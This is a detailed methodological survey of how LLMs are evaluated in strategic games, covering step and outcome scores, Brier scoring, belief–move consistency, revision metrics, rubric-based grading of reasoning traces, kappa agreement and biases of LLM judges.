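Suppose a set of positions contains ten winning moves, and the model labels eight moves as winning, six of them correctly. With two false alarms and four misses, its F1 score is 12 / 18, or 0.67, compared with 0 for a model that always answers "none".

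The step score for a game is the average over its subproblems and runs from 0 to 1. The outcome score runs from −1 to 1. In most games, it is wins minus losses, divided by the number of matches. In poker and negotiation, it is the reward earned as a share of the maximum.

Lin and colleagues tested 17 models from 2023 and 2024. In every game, each model played 20 matches against each of the others. GPT-4o had the highest average on both scores, with 0.52 for steps and 0.42 for results. The two averages in their table have a correlation of 0.92 across the models, but the scores can differ widely in single games.

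| Game | Model | Steps | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Pong | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.96 | −0.03 |
| Pong | GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Texas hold'em | GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Texas hold'em | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.47 | −0.23 |
| Texas hold'em | Gemini Pro | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best step score in Pong but mediocre results. From the recordings, Lin and colleagues found that it predicted the ball's position correctly but then always tried to centre its paddle there, although the prompt included advice to hit the ball with the corner. Because the game skips frames, exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle then jittered around the target and occasionally missed.

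In poker, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes misread its hand, such as taking two pair for a full house, and then bet everything. An average step score counts this mistake like any other wrong answer, although it can lose a player all their chips. Gemini Pro, by contrast, got nearly all the questions wrong and still did well. The paper doesn't explain why, but Gemini Pro may have benefited from timid opponents, because even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes folded when they could have stayed in for free.

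### What a fixed list of questions misses

A model can answer every question correctly and still choose a losing move if the questions leave out something important. In tic-tac-toe, GAMEBoT asks, for each player, whether that player can complete a line on their next move. Suppose X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. Neither player can complete a line, so the correct answer to both questions is no. But if O takes a corner, X has to block in the last corner, which gives X two open lines, and O can block only one. O could avoid this loss by taking a side square, but neither question helps a player see that.

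Other questions are too hard to separate strong players from weak ones. One Othello subproblem is to find the squares where a player could wedge a piece between two of the opponent's stable pieces on the edge. No model's F1 score on it was above 0.05, even though GPT-4o had a good record in the game (0.35), so the subproblem just lowers every model's average.

A fixed list also penalizes models that reason differently. In a later test on Connect Four, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drew 8–8 with OpenAI's o1-preview, but its step score was 0.18, compared with 0.85 for o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly stopped to reconsider and often didn't give the required answers. Evaluators should report missing and wrong answers separately, because a model that leaves out an answer may still have seen the threat. Lin and colleagues had already loosened the prompt for reasoning models because they found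 that a strict sequence of steps could hinder these models.

Asking the questions can also change how a model plays. Lin and colleagues had models play against themselves, with the full prompt on one side and a prompt that asked only for a move on the other. With the full prompt, GPT-4o won 18 of 20 games of tic-tac-toe and lost two, and in Connect Four it won 15 and lost five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained less, with nine wins, seven draws and four losses in tic-tac-toe. The full prompt includes strategy advice as well as questions, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. GAMEBoT therefore measures how well a model plays with this help, which may not match how well it plays without it.

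### Scoring a prediction

The subproblems in Pong have a definite answer that a player can work out from the position. An opponent's next move usually doesn't, so a fair score has to allow for uncertainty. The usual solution is to ask the model for a probability p and calculate the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If a model predicts a 70% chance that its opponent will bet, and the opponent bets, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the opponent checks, the score is 0.49. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

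Suppose the opponent really does bet 70% of the time. The table gives the average score for three forecasts.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 |

Forecasting the true probability gives the lowest average score, so a model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. In this example, a forecast of 90% scores no better on average than a forecast of 50%. But even a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 here, and could get 0 against an opponent that always bets. Brier scores are therefore comparable only when the models predict the same opponents. If the opponent is a program, the evaluator knows its true probability q and can use (p − q)², which is 0 for a perfect forecast whatever the opponent does.

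Evaluators can also check calibration, meaning whether events a model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) tested the calibration of 394 statements that models made during a game with hidden information, and found them fluent but poorly calibrated.

### Early tests of prediction

The first evaluations of this kind used simpler scores. In *MAgIC*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had models play two hidden-role party games against GPT-4. They asked each model what roles the other players had and what those players had concluded about one another. The reasoning score is the share of these answers that are correct. A model that gets eight of ten roles right but only two of ten conclusions scores 50%, the same as a model that gets five of each, so it would be better to report the two kinds of answer separately. The judgement score is the share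 of a model's votes that are correct.

*MAgIC* has seven such measures, and models that did well on them also won more often. Some agreement was inevitable because the deception measure, for instance, includes the share of games that a model wins as the deceiver.

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), by the same team as the 2024 survey, compared GPT-4's predictions of its opponents' numbers with the numbers they chose. The model played ten rounds of a version of the beauty contest against four opponents, with a target of 0.8 times the average. One prompt asked it to predict the others' numbers before choosing its own. A second method ran the model separately in each opponent's place and gave the resulting guesses to the player. These guesses were closer to what the opponents did, and the player won 65% of rounds, compared with 40% with the first prompt.

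Asking for a prediction doesn't seem to have helped by itself. It yielded 40%, while the seven results for an ordinary prompt to think step by step average 42%, not the 32% the paper reports.

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests prediction as the second of three abilities, after understanding the situation and before making a plan. Its questions come from recorded war games on a Chinese online platform.

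| Part | Questions | Task | People's scores | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | 424 | Identify units and terrain on a map and judge who is ahead | 79.9 | Doubao-v1, 58.2 |
| Opponent | 420 | Infer an opponent's attitude to risk and reward from its moves, or predict its next move from a description of that attitude | 77.9 to 85.7 | DeepSeek R1, 49.1 |
| Plan | 364 | Choose or write a plan | 45.0 to 92.3 | GPT-4.1, 60.0 |

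The ranges cover groups of people with different levels of expertise. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps are weak evidence about current ones. Splitting the test into parts is more useful, because an evaluator could in principle use the parts to find out whether a bad plan came from misreading the map or from misjudging the opponent. Yin and colleagues couldn't do this for any one model, because they tested a different group of models on each part. The plan scores also differ in kind from the other scores, because a language model graded the plans by a rubric.

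### Whether the move fits the prediction

A prediction is useful to a player only if it affects the move. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested this link with three small open models (Qwen, Mistral and OLMo) in five games with hidden information. After each move, they asked the model in a separate request what it believed the opponent was hiding. The request didn't include the move and came too late to influence it.

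Take Kuhn poker again. A model holds the queen, and the opponent bets. If the opponent plays the equilibrium, it has the jack 25% of the time and the king 75%. Suppose the model says 50% for each. Kingston and colleagues measure the error by the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability the model would have to move to correct its answer:

½ × (|0.50 − 0.25| + |0.50 − 0.75|) = 0.25

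When the models kept no memory of earlier hands, their stated beliefs differed from the equilibrium answer by 0.25 to 0.29 on average. Not all of this difference is error. The researchers used the equilibrium as the standard for all four opponents, including a program that always bets, against which 50% is the correct belief.

The researchers then checked whether the move was a best response to the model's stated belief. With a 50% belief, calling with the queen is the better move, so folding is inconsistent with that belief. The models' moves fitted their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random moves. Part of the problem was that the models often made the same move regardless of the information they had. In situations where their moves varied, Qwen was 19 percentage points above chance, Mistral 17 above and OLMo 4 below.

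Kingston and colleagues don't conclude that the models ignored their own beliefs. A model may have chosen its move based on one belief and stated another when asked later. Checking whether stated beliefs match internal ones requires a different kind of test. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures whether models revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires when they receive new evidence.

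Asking a model for its prediction before it moves ties the prediction more closely to the choice, but it can also change the choice. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play 50 rounds of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The payoffs are the same as in matching pennies, so the seeker wants to match the opponent's choice and the hider wants to avoid matching it. In one version, the model had to describe the opponent's strategy and predict the opponent's next choice before making its own.

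Asking the questions raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9.0 points a match (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1) against a program that models how its opponent learns. Its gain as seeker was small and could have been chance. Qwen2.5-32B's score fell with the questions, by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider, against a much simpler program that repeats a choice that worked and switches after a loss. The Qwen comparison is less reliable because the versions with and without questions ran under somewhat different conditions, and one of the hider's instructions was ambiguous. Still, an evaluator who wants to know how a model normally plays should run some matches without the questions.

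Hide-and-seek also shows that a better forecast doesn't always lead to a better move. Suppose the model is the seeker and the opponent hides in the left place 60% of the time.

| Forecast for left | Squared error, (p − 0.6)² | Seeker's best response to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | 0.012 | Right (wrong) |
| 51% | 0.008 | Left (correct) |
| 99% | 0.152 | Left (correct) |

The forecast of 49% is much more accurate than the forecast of 99%, but it leads to the wrong choice. In this game, the move depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 50%. A model can therefore play well with poor forecasts. An evaluator who wants to measure its understanding of the opponent needs the forecasts as well as the payoffs.

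Xie and colleagues also tried to find out where GPT-5.4 had difficulty. On 54 decisions from recorded matches, it chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it first had to estimate what the opponent expected the other player to do, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers replaced its estimate with the true value. The model had trouble forming a correct belief, but it usually chose well when given one. In GENSTRAT, the same model also did better when it was told its opponent's strategy.

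### Revisions after a failure

An evaluator can also record how a model changes its strategy between rounds, without asking it questions. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called AdvGameBench. Its three games are a tower defence game, a card battle and a turn-based fight between characters with different elements. The model chooses its units or skills within a budget, a simulator plays out the battle, and the model sees the result and may revise its plan for the next round.

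Besides the win rate, the benchmark has four main measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Over-correction risk rate | The share of failures after which the model submits a revised plan |
| Correction success rate | The share of revisions that turn a loss into a win or remove a rule violation |
| Improvement slope | The trend in a model's win rate over repeated rounds against the same kind of opponent |
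| Over-budget ratio | The share of turns in which the model's plan costs more than the rules allow |

The over-correction risk rate is misleadingly named. It counts every revision after a failure, even though a player who has just lost often has good reason to change something. "Revision rate" would be a clearer name.

Yuan and colleagues report 4,320 rounds with 12 models, although they give the number of rounds as 4,752 in their discussion. They conclude that the precision of revisions matters more than their frequency. The table below shows results for five of the models. Its last column is the product of the two before it, which is only an estimate of the share of all failures that a model repaired because the percentages are averages over three games.

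| Model | Win rate | Failures followed by a revision | Revisions that succeeded | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 24.5% | 78.6% | 19% |
| o3 | 74.2% | 40.0% | 73.7% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.5% | 77.7% | 61.6% | 48% |
| Qwen-Max | 30.5% | 48.9% | 16.9% | 8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 25.6% | 81.6% | 24.3% | 20% |

By this estimate, o3-mini repaired about the same share of its failures as Qwen-Plus, and a much smaller share than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its revisions usually worked, but it made few of them. The paper's text gives its revision rate as 49.3%, twice the figure in the table, but even at that rate o3-mini would have repaired only about 39% of its failures. It won so often mainly because it failed less in the first place, so a high correction success rate is not enough to show that a model recovers well from failure.

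Across the 12 models, those that revised more often tended to revise less successfully, but the correlation of −0.51 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.093). Another passage in the paper gives −0.34, but the averages in its main table produce −0.51. Without o3 and o3-mini, the correlation nearly disappears (−0.04). These two strong reasoning models revised rarely and well, which isn't enough to support a general rule that models should revise less.

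The over-budget ratio correlates much more strongly with the win rate, at −0.95. But a plan that breaks the rules forfeits the match, so models that overspend are bound to win less. Qwen-Plus went over budget in about half its turns, which by itself would explain much of its poor record. The ratio is still worth reporting because it separates losses due to bad arithmetic from losses due to bad strategy.

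DeepSeek-R1 won the highest share of its first rounds, 75.0%, and then declined, while o3 and o3-mini both started at 58.3% and improved. The improvement slope for o3-mini was +0.041. Yuan and colleagues take DeepSeek-R1's decline as a sign of rigid strategy. It may be, but a model that starts with an unusually high win rate is also likely to fall back somewhat by chance, so evaluators should consider the slope together with the starting win rate.

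### Choosing whom to practise against

How a model prepares can also be informative. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models an hour each to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The models could practise against ten competitive human-written programs and three demo programs, read the records of those games and improve their code. Each model made five attempts, and its score was the average win rate of the five finished programs against a fixed list of opponents.

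The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, which came first, second and third, started playing these opponents early in the hour, while their own programs were still losing to them. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full rarely or never played them. The exception was Claude Fable 5.1, which practised almost entirely against weaker programs but scored 37, close to third place.

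Counting practice games doesn't interfere with the model's work, since the evaluator only needs the log. But nine models are too few to show why those that practice against stronger opponents end up with better programs. Losing to a strong opponent may expose flaws that games against a weak one would not. Models that are better at programming may also have a working program sooner, which leaves more time for difficult opponents. McPheeters could test this by assigning practice opponents at random and checking whether the models that face stronger ones still end up with better programs.

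## Grading the written reasoning

When a trace contains an argument that the opponent is probably bluffing, or a plan for the next two turns, someone has to read it to judge how good the reasoning is.

The evaluator first decides which text to grade, samples the moves and writes a rubric, which is a scale with a written description of each level. Next, the evaluator trains human graders or prompts an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's reasoning by the rubric. The graders then try the rubric on a small set of traces to see how well they agree before grading the whole sample.

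### The text and the sample

The graded text can be a model's full reasoning, a summary of it, or an explanation written after the move. Evaluators can't always choose which, because some developers hide the full reasoning. A summary may omit the steps that graders are looking for, and a later explanation may justify the move without showing how the model chose it. Grades are therefore comparable only between models that show the same kind of text. In GENSTRAT, the judge scored whatever reasoning was visible in a model's reply, so a model with hidden reasoning and a one-sentence reply gets low grades however long that reasoning was.

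The choice of which text to grade can even decide a study's result. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet play 100-hand poker sessions and graded the notes that the players kept about each other. Players with a notes file reached the upper levels of the scale, while players without one stayed at level 0 in all ten sessions. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary for this kind of opponent modelling. But they had told the second group not to create any files, so these players had no notes to grade and would have scored 0 whatever they thought about their opponents during a hand.

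A purely random sample of moves would consist mostly of common situations. Shadarevian and colleagues instead sampled separately from groups of moves defined by the model, its general strength, and how much the game depends on the opponent and on later play. They drew 10,740 moves by 13 model versions and analysed 9,778 of them, between 101 and 372 per game. Nearly all the moves they left out came from matches that used a different version of the game.

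### GENSTRAT's rubric

The rubric has three scales, each with a description, or anchor, for every level. Without anchors, one grader's 2 may be another's 3.

| Grade | Opponent modelling | Private information | Planning depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the opponent | Doesn't use the player's own cards as evidence | Considers only the current move |
| 1 | Mentions the opponent but treats them as fixed | Names the hand, perhaps with a short label such as "strong" | Mentions later turns without any conditions |
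| 2 | Works out what the opponent will probably do | Combines two private sources, or considers the chance of winning or the expected payoff | Contains one "if" about a later situation |
| 3 | Considers what the opponent expects the player to do | Does both | Contains two or more "ifs", in sequence or side by side |

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, received the rulebook, the player's prompt, the player's full reply and the chosen action. It did not score the quality of the move. The judge's prompt also had a fourth scale, for reasoning about risk, but Shadarevian and colleagues discarded those grades because they had dropped the matching measure of difficulty.

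Here is an invented trace from seed 4643, the game with eight cards in which a king counts 10 and a pair of jacks earns three extra points. The first round of betting is over, and the player can now risk a chip to look at one of the opponent's cards.

> I hold both jacks and a ten. That makes 35 points, which is strong. My opponent bet four chips, so they probably have both queens and will bet again in the last round. I'll risk a chip to peek. If I see a queen, I'll check in the last round. Otherwise I'll bet.

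- **Opponent modelling: 2.** The player predicts that the opponent will bet again. A 3 would require a thought about how the opponent sees the player, such as "they'll expect me to fold".
- **Private information: 1.** The player names the hand and calls it strong. A second grader might give a 2 for working out the 35 points, but the trace doesn't go on to estimate the chance of winning.
- **Planning depth: 2.** The plan has one "if", which depends on the card that the player sees.

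These grades are respectable, but the decision was bad because peeking doesn't help in this game. Someone who wrote "we'll both know everything after the draw, so I won't peek" would play better but get a lower grade on all three scales.

The judge deliberately does not grade the quality of moves, because regret already measures that in the solved games. If the judge graded it too, any link between good reasoning and good play would be partly built in. Keeping the reasoning grades separate from move quality let Shadarevian and colleagues test whether the grades were linked to chips won, and they found a link for private information and planning depth. But a high grade means only that a trace contains a certain kind of reasoning, not that the reasoning is correct or that it produced the move.

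Models did not write more about the future in games that require more foresight. Of the three grades, only opponent modelling rose with the matching measure of difficulty, and only by 0.04 points per standard deviation. Planning grades were lower in games with more possible situations. The models may reason in much the same way whatever the game, or a count of "ifs" may be too crude to detect a difference.

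### Other ways to code a trace

GENSTRAT's scales draw partly on the one that Lin and Hou used for their poker notes, which has six levels:

- **0:** nothing about a particular opponent
- **1:** a frequency, such as "folds 30%"
- **2:** a trait, such as "aggressive player"
- **3:** a prediction with a condition, such as what a check on the next card would mean
- **4:** a plan based on what the player believes about the opponent
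- **5:** a belief about how the opponent sees the player

When a note fell between two levels, the judge had to choose the lower one, which is a sensible rule for borderline cases like the 35 points above. The order of the levels is more debatable, because "Folds 30%" ranks below "aggressive player" even though the number would be much more useful to a player deciding whether to bluff.

The scale also doesn't measure whether a note is true, so a player can reach level 3 or 4 with a detailed theory that is wrong. When Lin and Hou compared 56 descriptions of opponents with how those opponents had played, 55.4% were right about the direction of the difference, which isn't significantly better than chance. However, the more emphatic descriptions tended to be about players who stood out more.

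Another approach is to check which methods a trace uses. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the rules of 121 board games, mostly unfamiliar variants of tic-tac-toe. Without playing, the models had to estimate how likely each side was to win and how much fun the game would be. OpenAI's o3 then answered three yes-or-no questions about each trace. The table gives the share of yes answers for traces about who would win.

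| Does the trace... | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| play out moves turn by turn? | 15.4% | 34.7% | 43.8% |
| compare the game with another game? | 76.9% | 76.8% | 82.6% |
| calculate anything? | 44.8% | 38.1% | 47.0% |

These models therefore relied on comparisons far more than on imagined play. The estimates of some models, such as o3 and GPT-5, closely matched those of programs that simulate play, so Collins and colleagues had wondered whether the models did the same. But they couldn't check o3 or GPT-5, because the reasoning of both is hidden. They also caution that o3 coded each trace only once and that two of the researchers checked only a few of its answers.

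A trace can get a yes even if the model uses the method badly. In one of the printed traces, DeepSeek-R1 writes that five-in-a-row on a 15 × 15 board is a draw with perfect play, and in another it writes that the first player wins. At least one of these claims must be wrong, but both would get a yes because both are comparisons with another game.

Sorting traces by keywords takes even less work, but it can miss faulty reasoning. In a Connect Four trace published by Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, the model's stated plan is to block two opposing pieces stacked in column 2, but it plays in column 3, which can't block a vertical line in column 2. It also overlooks that the opponent already has three pieces on a diagonal and needs only a square higher up in column 3 to complete it. A program that looks for the word "block" would count this trace as defensive reasoning.

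The criteria for good reasoning also depend on the purpose of the grades. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model by having it play simple games against itself, and rewarded reasoning that might carry over to subjects such as mathematics. GPT-4 graded the model's written reasoning for abstract concepts, clear structure and general principles, and for whether the reasoning developed over several turns.

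In their low-grade example, a player with the lowest card folds because a bet usually means strength. In their high-grade example, a player lists two cases, gives each a probability of one half and compares the expected payoffs. The second trace shows more mathematics, but it doesn't explain why the cases should be equally likely. The first is fine as poker reasoning, since the lowest card can't win a showdown. GENSTRAT's opponent scale would rank the first trace higher because only that trace mentions the opponent.

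### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on a rubric is to have two graders work independently and count how often they agree. But graders who say yes to nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the traces. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of traces on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two graders decide whether each of 100 traces considers the opponent's view.

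| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 85 |
| Both say no | 40 | 1 |
| Only the first grader says yes | 10 | 7 |
| Only the second grader says yes | 10 | 7 |
| Agreement, pₒ | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Agreement by chance, pₑ | 0.50 | 0.853 |
| **Kappa** | **0.60** | **0.05** |

In the first set, each grader says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. In the second, each grader says yes 92% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.92² + 0.08², or about 0.853, so kappa is only about 0.05 even though the graders agree on 86 traces.

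The low kappa is a good reason to be cautious about the second set. Of the 15 traces that at least one grader marked "no", both graders marked only one "no". These graders can't reliably identify traces that ignore the opponent, but the sample contains so few of them that it's hard to tell whether the rubric or the graders are at fault. The evaluator should add more such traces and publish the four counts along with kappa.

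On a four-level scale from 0 to 3, plain kappa treats a disagreement between 2 and 3 the same as one between 0 and 3. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. For a difference of one level, linear weights give two thirds of full credit and quadratic weights give eight ninths. The choice of weighting can change kappa substantially. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two people gave the same label to 76 of 100 items, for a plain kappa of 0.557 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.806. A reported kappa of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret without the weights.

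Lin and Hou report a linearly weighted kappa of 0.81 between Claude Sonnet, which graded all 2,950 saved versions of the notes, and GPT-4o, which regraded 127 of them. The two judges chose the same level 79.5% of the time and never differed by more than one level. A keyword program reached only 0.44 against Claude, so the judges were responding to more than stock phrases. However, no people graded the notes, and Claude Sonnet was grading notes written by copies of itself.

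Shadarevian and colleagues made a broader comparison for GENSTRAT, in which four judges from three model families (Gemini, Claude and GPT) graded the same 869 traces. Judges from different families agreed as closely as two judges from the same family did, and all four ranked the 13 model versions in nearly the same order. The results are therefore unlikely to come from one judge's peculiarities. However, the comparison can't reveal errors that all four judges share, and models trained on similar text may well share some.

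Feng and colleagues used both people and models as graders, in separate checks. Five experts rated 50 games on two scales from 1 to 5. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle more than two graders, was about 0.75. Three LLM judges regraded about 200 games by the rubric used in training, with kappas of 0.61 to 0.71 between pairs of judges. Both results are decent, but they don't show that the models agree with the experts, because the two groups used different scales.

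Graders often agree much more on averages than on single traces. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on planning experiments, compared an LLM judge with two human graders. The judge's correlations with the two people were 0.862 and 0.920 across the models' average grades, but 0.590 and 0.723 across individual traces. The correlation between the two people fell similarly, from 0.940 to 0.651, so the cause is probably the difficulty of the task rather than a weakness of the judge. Grades like these can support a ranking of models, but they are a poor basis for judging a single trace to be bad.

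Judges agree more closely with people when the questions are narrower. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), graders only had to decide whether a model mostly tried to solve a problem or mostly concluded that it was unsolvable. The judge's kappa with each of two people was 0.94. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single judge asked for an overall verdict agreed poorly with people, but five judges with one specific question each did far better, with an F1 score of 0.93. But the easiest questions to agree on may not be the most interesting. For example, graders can count "ifs" more consistently than they can judge whether a plan makes sense.

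An LLM judge should also give consistent verdicts when it grades the same trace more than once. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) graded ten traces ten times each and got the same verdict on a rubric item 98.3% of the time. Consistency is a useful minimum requirement, although a judge can also repeat the same mistake.

*BiasTrace* (2026), a study of how reasoning leads to biased answers, combines these steps on a modest scale. The researchers refined their definitions on 12 traces, and two people then independently labelled about 100 more. The researchers used a small share of these to choose the judge model and its prompt, and kept the rest for the final test, because a judge will look better than it is on the traces used to select it. Agreement varied a lot from label to label, and the researchers dropped two labels whose kappa stayed below 0.3. They used the judge on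 the full set only after this.

### Common errors and what to do about them

Baron and Hershey's students rated the same medical decision higher when the patient lived, and graders of reasoning can make the same error. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, the correctness of the final answer almost completely determined whether experts called the response sound. The match was 0.974 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That may be reasonable in engineering, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer, though responses with correct answers did contain 178 incorrect steps, nearly all of them calculation errors. In poker, a lucky card can make bad reasoning look good. LLM judges can also make this mistake, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists as "fallacy oversight".

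Graders should assess the reasoning without knowing the result. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), which tests reasoning about text in images, deletes the line with the final answer from the trace before the judge reads it. In a game, graders shouldn't see who won, the opponent's hidden cards or any later moves. Withholding this information is easy for reasoning written before a move but harder for notes written between hands, which often include earlier results.

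When graders can't avoid seeing the outcome, a warning against judging the reasoning by it may help. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) studied models that write down lessons from their own past runs, including sound decisions that failed by chance. When the instructions included three sentences about decision quality, the rate at which models later chose the worse of two tools after such a failure fell to 7.5%. A judge's prompt could include a similar note, but this would need its own test because judging someone else's reasoning is a different task.

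**Length and fluency.** In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took a Polish legal exam, and the human examiners found that professional-sounding answers hid serious logical errors. Another language model's grades differed substantially from the examiners' grades. Model judges may also prefer longer answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that this bias particularly affects judges that answer immediately, and that letting them reason first made them more robust to every bias tested.

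Anchored levels help reduce bias toward fluent writing, since a judge has to find a specific feature instead of forming a general impression. They don't solve the problem of length, because a rambling trace has more chances to include a second "if" on GENSTRAT's planning scale. An evaluator can test whether the judge is rewarding length by padding some traces with repetition, grading them again, and checking whether the grades rise.

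In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges most preferred answers labelled as coming from an expert, followed by a human, a language model and an unknown source, in that order. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" between two answers changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 18 percentage points. The judges rarely mentioned the labels in their explanations, so reading those explanations won't reveal the problem.

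A previous grade can also sway a judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred correctly. After seeing a false verdict from a supposed expert, it still lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the run. Evaluators should remove names, labels and earlier grades before grading.

**Self-preference.** Removing names isn't enough to stop model judges from favouring their own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' identities removed only about 8% of the bias. Presumably judges favour answers that resemble what they would have written, whether or not they recognize the author.

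Even with precise criteria, LLM judges can favor their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on requirements that a program could check. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark it as met if the answer was their own. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

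A better solution is to use a judge from outside the group being tested, as *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) did for programming plans, but that is difficult when a tournament includes every major developer. The alternative is to regrade a sample with judges from other families and see whether the ranking changes. In *BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical proofs, the scores were almost identical when Grok 4 Fast replaced GPT-5 mini as judge. The regrading of 869 GENSTRAT traces was a similar check, needed because the main judge and several of the players were Gemini models.

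A judge that doesn't understand a position can't tell a good plan from a bad one, and a more expensive model isn't always more reliable. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a frontier model praised faulty code for a task about time intervals. It solved the task itself in only one of three attempts, and its own solutions contained much the same error. A cheaper model solved the task all three times and was harder to fool. It cost between 3 and 15 pence to have each judge do the tasks first. In games, an evaluator could have the judge play some solved positions and exclude that judge if its moves have high regret.

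Evaluators can also give the judge the facts it would otherwise have to work out. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) used three scales from 0 to 2, one of them for factual accuracy. For that scale, the judge received the chance of winning, the likely hands and the price of staying in, all from a poker solver. To check the judge, the researchers wrote 20 traces in the style of a professional, and it gave them all full marks. A judge that gave every trace full marks would also pass this check, so the set needs flawed traces as well, such as the one about the useless peek.

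*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) did something similar for chess. The judge saw an engine's analysis of the position, and the researchers held accuracy constant when comparing the quality of reasoning, so that a model couldn't score higher just by getting more answers right. They repeated the comparison with judges from three developers.

**Errors that remain.** If people have graded part of the sample, the evaluator can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the totals. Suppose a judge says yes to 80% of the traces that really consider the opponent and, by mistake, to 10% of those that don't. If it says yes to 45% of a model's traces, the true share is

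(0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 50%

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two error rates into a fuller statistical method, which can also account for a judge whose accuracy varies across the data. Such variation can bias comparisons between models. If the judge wrongly answers yes for 20% of traces from its own model family and 10% of the rest, a single correction would leave models in that family with an advantage, so the evaluator needs human grades for each family separately.

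## Testing whether the written reasoning explains the move

A trace can earn high grades and still reveal little about why the model chose its move. Suppose a model holds the queen in Kuhn poker and the opponent bets. The model writes: "This opponent bets only with the king. Calling would lose two chips and folding loses one, so I fold." An evaluator can ask three separate questions about this trace:

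- **Is the reasoning correct?** It isn't if the opponent sometimes bluffs with the jack.
- **Does the move follow from the reasoning?** It does, because folding is the best response to an opponent who never bluffs.
- **Did the reasoning cause the move?** The trace alone can't settle this. If the model also folds when the prompt states that the opponent bets every hand, it probably folds queens whatever it writes.

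Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the move. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that even a completely faithful trace may be wrong.

### Comparing the move with the trace

The easiest check is whether the model plays the move recommended in its trace. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had three models play Texas hold'em and state their decision on a separate labelled line before submitting their move. The stated decision differed from the submitted move in 0.7% of decisions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although DeepSeek wrote the labelled line in only 62% of its replies.

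Wang also tried a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise". It found apparent contradictions 26.4% of the time for Haiku and 22.0% of the time for Flash-Lite. But the program frequently picked the wrong move, because players often mention a move before rejecting it ("I could call here, but raising is stronger"). Evaluators who run this check should therefore ask for the decision in a fixed format.

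Small models sometimes make a move that contradicts their written reasoning. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that folding a ten and a three was best, but then raised.

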